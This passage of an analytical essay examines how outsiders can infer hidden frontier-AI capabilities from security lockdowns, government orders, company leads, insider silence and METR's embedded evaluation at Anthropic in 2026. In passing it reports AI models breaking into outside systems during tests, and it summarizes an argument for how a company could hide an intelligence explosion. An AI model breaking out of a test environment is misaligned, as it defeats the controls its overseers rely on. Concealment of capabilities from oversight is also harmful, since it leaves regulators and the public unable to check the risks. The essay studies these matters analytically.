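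In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. An outsider would need the same answers before treating an order against one company as evidence that the company is ahead of its competitors.

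GPT-5.6 Sol's performance is a reason to doubt that any lead was large. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 11 weeks earlier, in April, on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI did not claim that Sol was competitive with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

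The order was therefore decent evidence that Mythos 5 was good at hacking, but it added little to what the public already knew. Anthropic had been describing Mythos models that way since April, and dozens of companies had used one. Government action would reveal more about a model that nobody outside the company had tried. After the dispute, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to any model that "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. If officials began a long examination of an unannounced Anthropic model, outsiders could reasonably infer that the company thought the model met that description.

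Routine government testing would be weaker evidence of hidden capabilities, and government oversight is becoming more routine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Because this requirement applies to all of them, it can't show which one is ahead.

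### Vetting foreign researchers

The directive lasted 18 days, but it left companies unsure whether foreign employees could keep working on their best models. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected.

The case for stricter limits is that checks on individuals can fail, and a spy may need to succeed only once. A researcher may have no suspicious contacts when hired and come under pressure from a foreign government later, a danger Anthropic described in its securities filing. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 foreign researchers, five of whom would pass on secrets. A ban stops all five and shuts out 995 innocent people. Individual checks might catch three of the five and wrongly exclude 50 others. The dispute is largely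 about whether the two missed spies could do more damage than losing the other 945 innocent researchers would.

Just Security argues that it would suffer greatly. By one estimate, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and China recruits many of the same people. The article recommends matching the checks to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons, would face questions about travel, foreign contacts and financial ties. The few who can move raw model weights would get the closest scrutiny. In the example above, this system would make the two missed spies less dangerous because most employees can't reach the weights.

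Federal law limits when employers can choose either approach. It generally forbids them to discriminate by national origin. It also forbids them to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and most permanent residents, unless another law or a government contract requires citizenship. A company can therefore question staff about their foreign contacts, but it can't refuse to employ Americans because they were born in China. It must also keep a foreign employee away from technology that requires an export license until the government grants one. Each application covers one person, and the usual exceptions for citizens of partner countries don't extend to Chinese citizens. US policy is to refuse licenses to share technical data covered by the stricter arms-export rules with Chinese citizens.

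In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that uses an outside firm for a background investigation must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it is about. Just Security suggests that the government could carry out the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a small number of jobs.

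This debate makes security measures harder to interpret. Companies in other industries manage foreign employees' access with a technology control plan, which typically combines physical security, information security, staff screening and training. Just Security recommends that every frontier developer whose foreign staff might see controlled information adopt such a plan and log employees' exchanges with internal models. From outside, a company following this advice would look much like one that had just made a breakthrough. Since June 2026 every developer has had a legal reason to consider such measures, so adopting them is weaker evidence of a new capability than it would have been a year earlier.

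### A blacklisted company with a leading model

Anthropic had been on bad terms with the administration well before Fable 5. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would favor it. Anthropic later got into a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose." Anthropic wanted to rule out controlling autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using them. According to Herrera and Nolan, no American business had received the designation before. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

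In the spring of 2026, the military was shunning Anthropic while other agencies were helping it decide who should get access to Mythos. An observer who ranked companies by their closeness to the government would have put Anthropic near the bottom just as it released the model officials feared most. At the G7 summit in France that June, Sam Altman of OpenAI sat beside President Trump, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat across the room.

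Government hostility isn't a reliable sign of capability either. The Pentagon's interest in Anthropic's models suggests that they were useful, but the two sides fell out over terms of use. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* raised the possibility that the June directive was retribution for that quarrel. If so, the directive is weaker evidence of the models' capabilities. Suppose officials would restrict a company 30 percent of the time if it had a uniquely dangerous model, and 3 percent of the time if it didn't. A restriction would then have a likelihood ratio of 10. If a feud raised the second figure to 15 percent, the ratio would fall to 2.

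By this reasoning, a restriction on a company the government likes is more informative than one on a company it dislikes. A feud doesn't explain why officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, so the request is fairly good evidence that they took the model's hacking abilities seriously. But they may have felt that, after stopping Anthropic, they could hardly let its main rival release a new model unchecked.

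## From a valuable capability to a unique one

A company may be guarding something important that its rivals also have. An observer who says "they must have something big" could mean that the company has something valuable, that this thing is a capability, that the company believes no rival has it, or that this belief is correct.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. The files that Linwei Ding took from Google were valuable enough for a jury to convict him of economic espionage, but they described chips and supercomputer software, not model capabilities. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's information tenting limited access to both new products and sensitive algorithms, so an outsider who knew only that OpenAI had restricted access to a project could not tell whether it involved a product or an algorithm.

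A company may also be guarding a real capability that other companies have. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption in 2026, both restricted access to the findings, though neither was the only company with that ability.

A company may wrongly believe that it alone has a capability. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Anyone at the company who thought no rival had a proof would have learned otherwise about four hours later, when OpenAI published one.

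To find out whether a company's belief is correct, an observer has to look at its rivals.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's o1, codenamed Strawberry, is the best-documented test case, because outsiders now know what OpenAI's restrictions on the project protected and when a competitor caught up. OpenAI previewed o1 on September 12, 2024. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned at length before answering and did about as well as o1 on many standard benchmarks.

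If an observer had heard in the summer of 2024 that OpenAI had closed Strawberry to most of its staff, they could have concluded with some confidence that the project was valuable, since OpenAI was accepting slower work to protect it.

Outsiders could reasonably have guessed that OpenAI was protecting a capability, but it also restricted access to projects for new products. Better evidence appeared in the press before the release. *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds*, an article in the technology news site The Information, reported in its headline that OpenAI was also using Strawberry to develop another model, Orion. Officials seldom need an early look at an ordinary product, and a system that helps build the next model must have some useful capability. But this evidence came from reporting on the model, not from anything outsiders could observe about OpenAI's security.

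The restrictions were almost no help in judging whether a rival had the same capability, because OpenAI would have had good reason to restrict access to the project even if Google had been running a similar one. No competitor had released a comparable model when o1 appeared. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek lasted a little over four months from release to release, or about ten weeks if the R1 preview that DeepSeek put online in November 2024 counts as catching up.

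Release dates are a rough measure, because companies hold models back for different lengths of time:

lead = gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

The two releases were four months apart. If OpenAI had a working o1 six months before the preview, and DeepSeek had R1 one month before releasing it, the real lead was 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months. If OpenAI held its model for one month and DeepSeek for two, the lead was three months. These holding times are invented, but OpenAI certainly held its model for some time, since it was showing Strawberry to officials before September.

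Releasing o1 also helped end OpenAI's lead. The release showed competitors that the approach worked and gave them answers they could use for distillation. If OpenAI had kept o1 to itself, it might have stayed ahead for longer.

After DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. Anthropic had thought for over a year that DeepSeek was probably the most capable developer in China. A company can know who its strongest rivals are and still have trouble predicting when one will catch up.

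R1 had been out for about six months when the restrictions became public, so anyone who took them as a sign that OpenAI had a unique capability was inferring a lead that had already ended.

### The proofs of November 2026

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. It implies that computing the permanent, a standard formula applied to an n × n table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

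Anthropic and OpenAI proved slightly different versions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum number of operations as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) in Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) in OpenAI's, where Ω means "at least some constant times." Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n, which can be written as exp(k log n). Anthropic's result is stronger because its bound grows a little faster.

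These differences suggest that neither company copied the other. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) describes them as independent. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's proof, it probably wouldn't have published a weaker result.

Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude, according to 张. An observer who noticed unusual security around that model in early November could have correctly inferred that it was remarkable, but would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI had nothing like it.

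The four hours between the two publications do not measure Anthropic's lead. If each company had been equally likely to publish on any day in a two-month period, the chance of both publishing on the same day would have been only about 1 in 60. More likely, OpenAI already had a proof, or nearly had one, and published when it saw Anthropic's. OpenAI may even have found its proof first.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic released on November 20, is better evidence of a lead, because it came from Anthropic alone. A rival with a finished proof would have had a strong reason to publish it first. But a rival that was a month away had little reason to continue once Anthropic had published, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was ahead by a month or a year.

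Being first also depends on which problems a company tries, and OpenAI was the first to solve some. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released at once in October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. By late November Google was producing proofs too, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

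Being first to a single famous result should change an observer's mind only a little. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in mathematics and an 80 percent chance that they are level. Suppose also that a company that is ahead reaches a given famous result first 80 percent of the time, while level companies each do so half the time. The Riemann proof then has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6, and raises the probability that Anthropic is ahead from 20 percent to 29 percent. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a ratio of 20/50, or 0.4, and lowers that probability to 14 percent. An observer who remembered only the Riemann proof would therefore end up with twice the probability of one who counted both.

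Matching results can also make two companies' models seem more similar than they are, because researchers use both companies' tools. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, relays an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He had spent a year working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, using both Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved a major result about the equations, and he asked whether the company had trained it on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions. His suspicion was unconfirmed, but a company that did train on such sessions could match a rival's result without having an equally capable model.

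### How far apart the companies are

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are only a few months apart and "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted by StanislavKrym). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and small gaps make the sacrifice look larger.

Other evidence is broadly in line with his estimate for China. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In written testimony for an April 2026 congressional hearing, Kyle Chan put the lag at several months or more.

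The gap can look smaller on particular tests. scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, it ranked third on one independent index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic said in July that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize how close they were.

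The spring of 2026 is a good example of one American company having a real but short lead over another. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Anthropic as clearly ahead in AI for programming, with Mythos seeming to secure its lead. Yet OpenAI stayed close behind, and many people considered its GPT-5.5 as good as Anthropic's best generally available model.

Mythos also shows how much the holding time matters. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. OpenAI's Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been using the model widely inside the company for six weeks before the announcement, so its lead was about 17 weeks, minus however long OpenAI had been using Sol internally. If OpenAI had been using Sol for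 eight weeks, Anthropic's lead was about nine weeks.

Gaps of this size suggest a starting probability that a company has a unique capability. Suppose a leading company gains one important new capability a year, and a rival needs three months to match it. The company then has a unique capability for a quarter of the year. If news of its security measures takes more than three months to come out, a rival will usually have matched the capability before outsiders start to wonder about it.

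### One company or several

The most useful comparison is between a company and its competitors over the same period. If several tighten their security at once, a shared threat is the more likely cause. If only one does, the cause is probably specific to that company.

Coincidence is a poor explanation when several AI developers tighten security at about the same time. Suppose there are five leading developers, and each has a 10 percent chance of tightening its security in any quarter for reasons of its own. At least three would tighten in the same quarter in only 0.9 percent of quarters, or about once every 30 years. An observer who sees three of them tighten within a few months should look first for something that affected them all.

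Several security pushes overlapped in 2026, and they had different causes:

| Period | What changed | Who changed it | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Engineers moved to security, less access to weights | Anthropic | Its own situation: Mythos, two leaks and rapid growth |
| July and August | Pauses in training, stricter testing | OpenAI and Anthropic | Shared: models had broken into outside systems during tests |
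| August and September | Work on Astra halted, then its hacking abilities limited | OpenAI | Its own situation: Astra's test results |
| October and November | Camera in a conference room, a security sprint | OpenAI | Its own situation: the hidden recorder |
| December | Calls for a faster switch to new encryption | Eight technology companies | Shared: advances in breaking existing encryption |

Anthropic's effort in April fits the idea that a company acting alone may have an unusual capability, since Anthropic seemed to be ahead at the time.

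A company that acts alone still doesn't necessarily have a lead, as the hidden recorder shows. The Astra restrictions did concern a capability, and The Information reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had said met its critical threshold for cybersecurity. That made it a first under OpenAI's own policy, but not necessarily for the industry.

A problem at one company can also quickly give others a reason to act. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI relies heavily on Slack. So OpenAI had reason to check its own defenses after testers got into Anthropic's Slack. An observer should therefore count measures as joint even if they come several weeks apart.

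When several companies tighten security at the same time, it is less likely that only one of them has a new capability, but they may all have one, because rivals may advance together. In the same September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been progressing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. If three companies' models become dangerous within a few months of one another, all three have reason to tighten their security. Mainly strengthening containment, rather than adding counterintelligence staff, can suggest that they are responding to their own models and not to a shared threat.

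*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. The companies shared a threat, but only some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are known to have had a model that could find weaknesses in existing encryption. Oracle's support for the move is not evidence that it has such a model, since anyone who depends on existing encryption has a reason to want it replaced.

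All these comparisons require information about companies that did not make the news, which is scarce. Suppose three companies tighten their security at the same time, and reporters have an independent 50 percent chance of discovering each one's measures. In 43 percent of the cases where reporters discover anything, they will find only one company, and it will seem to have acted alone.

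## What compartmentalization does to the evidence of insiders

Compartmentalization means that fewer employees have used an unreleased model and could say what it can do. It may be a sign of a hidden capability, but it also makes it harder to find anyone who could confirm or deny that the capability exists.

Suppose each person who knows about a breakthrough has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is 1 − 0.99^n. The last column of the table gives the probability of a breakthrough for an observer who initially thought one 10 percent likely and then heard nothing for a year, assuming that nobody falsely reports one.

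| People who know | Chance that someone speaks within a year | Probability of a breakthrough after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 8.3% |

Insiders' silence is almost conclusive evidence against a hidden capability if 500 people would have known about it, but nearly worthless if only 20 would. This assumes that each of them had a 1 percent chance of speaking out. That figure is invented, and colleagues influence one another, but the number of people who know will matter a great deal at any plausible rate. Anthropic's promise that at least 200 employees will see its unredacted risk reports therefore has some value for outsiders too, because it sets a minimum size for the informed group.

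Employees who do speak may know only a fragment. One engineer might notice that a single job is using a whole data center, a tester might see surprisingly high scores from an unnamed model, and a salesperson might hear that a launch has slipped. Each observation can be explained in ordinary ways. Together they would suggest a hidden capability more strongly, but at a compartmentalized company the three can't share what they know. Even an employee with full clearance seldom knows what rivals have, so they can say little about whether a capability is unique.

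Insiders can also be sincerely wrong. Some Iraqi commanders believed their country had chemical weapons in reserve because only a handful of officials knew it had none. An AI company's staff might likewise assume that a closed room holds a breakthrough when the project inside is actually a prototype phone.

### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could go through even an intelligence explosion without telling anybody outside, and might want to. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field that matters.

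Some motives for secrecy are commercial. A company whose best model works as an automated scientist may gain more by using it for research than by selling it to millions of people, and news of rapid progress could make rivals race harder. Others concern governments. Officials might press the company to keep the model secret for military reasons, or the company might hide it from officials for fear that they would slow the work or take it over.

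The usual objection to claims of hidden capabilities is that hundreds of employees would have to know, and one of them would talk. According to the post, AI workers could replace many of those employees. A company can record everything an AI worker does, erase its memory and stop it from leaving. A very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move junior researchers to other projects, since a wave of departures would look suspicious. It could also use AI to watch for leaks and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

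Separating teams would also hinder work less than it does now, because an AI assistant could give each employee only the information a task required. The first version of OpenAI's information tenting lacked this flexibility.

The post lists objections besides leaks. Training may require a steady supply of data from customers. The data centers are visible in satellite images. A company can raise money more easily if it shows what it has built. Foreign spies would probably find out anyway, which gives a government less reason to insist on secrecy.

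The post's answer about data centers is fairly good. A data center that runs internal agents looks much like one that serves customers, and the company could build most of it beforehand. The post guesses a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion and suggests that the company could keep selling weaker models, or give limited access to a few customers such as trading firms. It says less about customer data and foreign spies. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning."

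Events in 2026 mostly support the objections. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares, which is within the range the post considered, but to sell them it had to file documents with the securities regulator. In an early November filing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its November 10 filing, it said it had met the threshold, partly because of models it expected to build. Employees talked too, as the Axios report on unreleased models showed. Complete secrecy therefore looks difficult for a company that depends on public investors. Partial secrecy is easier and already exists, since outsiders know that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but have seen little of the evidence.

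### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling information in an open letter on October 8, and that OpenAI replied the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust."

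OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had earlier contributed to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

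Both sides could be partly right, since a company can ask an employee to talk to an evaluator but still forbid them to share certain documents. An outsider can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy said, and neither side has published that.

The researchers feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because employees who don't know exactly what is forbidden have reason to avoid saying anything that might be. Fear matters most at a company that has already restricted what its staff can see. In the earlier example, halving each person's chance of speaking to 0.5 percent lowers the chance that anyone speaks from 99 to 92 percent if 500 people know, and from 18 to about 10 percent if 20 do.

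The dismissals did not silence everyone, since the Axios report came out less than two months later. But its sources gave only anonymous descriptions, whereas an evaluator can ask to see the records. If employees become more willing to talk to reporters than to evaluators, outsiders will hear many claims they can't check.

Employees who speak publicly also have to persuade people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* expects readers to dismiss claims like "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research" as hype, but is a little more hopeful about claims that a model has caused real harm. A commenter on the post thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a lot of internal correspondence. The commenter also pointed out that a company could discredit true leaks in advance by arranging false ones.

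Gathering proof is risky for employees. Software that looks for sensitive data leaving a company will flag an employee who copies logs, whatever the motive, and the company may treat the copying as theft. Legal protection from dismissal would reduce the risk, especially if it covered reports to a regulator or an evaluator with its own access to the company's records. The employee could then explain which records to look at without taking any.

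### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them and noted that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access.

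Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers and workspace. They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. These terms are better than those described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that review, METR had only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing.

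METR had already begun a larger study in August, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and went through internal figures on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

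The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than theirs. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it.

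Outsiders could hardly have discovered this acceleration from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of internal models make that argument untenable. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so even specialists changed their minds after getting access.

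Access also revealed how much a company's wording can hide. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Both versions were consistent with the facts, but a reader of the public one would have formed a lower estimate.

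But the public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could name the kinds of evidence it had seen, including measures of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe what the evidence showed.

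Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a small clue, because it implies that the company thinks at least some rivals lack this information. It doesn't imply that all of them lack it, since a company level with its closest competitor would still not want to help the ones further behind.

Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to make assumptions instead. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, tried to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. For example, if each used to supply half the progress, and computing power is growing no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

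Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra got a range of four to nine times, then raised the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally, but the calculation depends heavily on the simple model and might have been unnecessary if the figures had not been redacted.

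METR's access was also incomplete. It could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it still has some reason to soften its criticism since, as it acknowledged, criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

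### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports would make outsiders less dependent on a company's goodwill. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing rules. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to submit quarterly summaries of these assessments. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how a model has been used and is expected to be used. Neither specifies what a company must reveal about its internal models, so a developer could comply with a few vague sentences.

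Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for companies, several of which would help an observer interpret a lockdown. A company would say whether its internal models are far ahead of its public ones in any important field, such as hacking. It would report scores on a few standard tests after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. It would also state roughly how many employees can use the internal models, how senior they are, and what restrictions apply. If the number of employees with access fell from 2,000 to 50 between two reports, outsiders would know that the company had restricted access and roughly when, without waiting for an anonymous source.

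Publishing these answers could prompt a company's rivals to speed up. If the company revealed a sudden shift of computing power to internal work, for example, they would know that something had changed. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend publishing summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details only to regulators or evaluators who keep them confidential. That protects the company, but the public still has to trust someone else's reading of evidence it can't see, much as it does with METR's assessment.

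### The security cost of letting outsiders check

Giving more evaluators access gives spies more people to recruit and hackers more organizations to attack. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a credential for running public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

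An evaluator's job also conflicts with compartmentalization. The top level of RAND's scale for algorithmic secrets bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Someone judging whether a company's research is accelerating has to combine information from training, testing, staffing and forecasts, and therefore ends up knowing more than most employees do. Working on the company's computers in its offices makes it easier to keep files from leaving, but evaluators still remember what they learned. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. If a rival of Anthropic had made the offer and the person had accepted, they could have taken some of what METR learned with them.

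These risks are a good reason to have few evaluators and vet them carefully, but a weaker reason to have none, since a company that trusts hundreds of its own staff with a model can probably find six outsiders it trusts as much. In 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies both limit who could use advanced internal models, possibly through security clearances, and give cleared staff and government agencies a document describing each model's abilities and safeguards before internal use began.

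The harder disagreement is over how much of the evidence the public should see. Before METR's assessment appeared, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, because the science is young and has no settled methods for an auditor to apply. The assessment supports this view, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently if they could see it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

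An evaluator could say whether one company has a capability that its competitors lack without describing how any model works, for example by publishing the sentence "neither company is more than three months ahead in this field." Explaining why research has accelerated may require more disclosure, because the evaluator may have to describe methods that a rival could copy.

But the evaluator would need to have seen the internal models of both companies. The internal data in METR's November assessment came from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the monitoring of AI agents, but that exercise did not measure how far ahead OpenAI was. Each company would have to let in people who also knew its rival's secrets, and those people would be more valuable to a spy than almost anyone on either company's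 staff.
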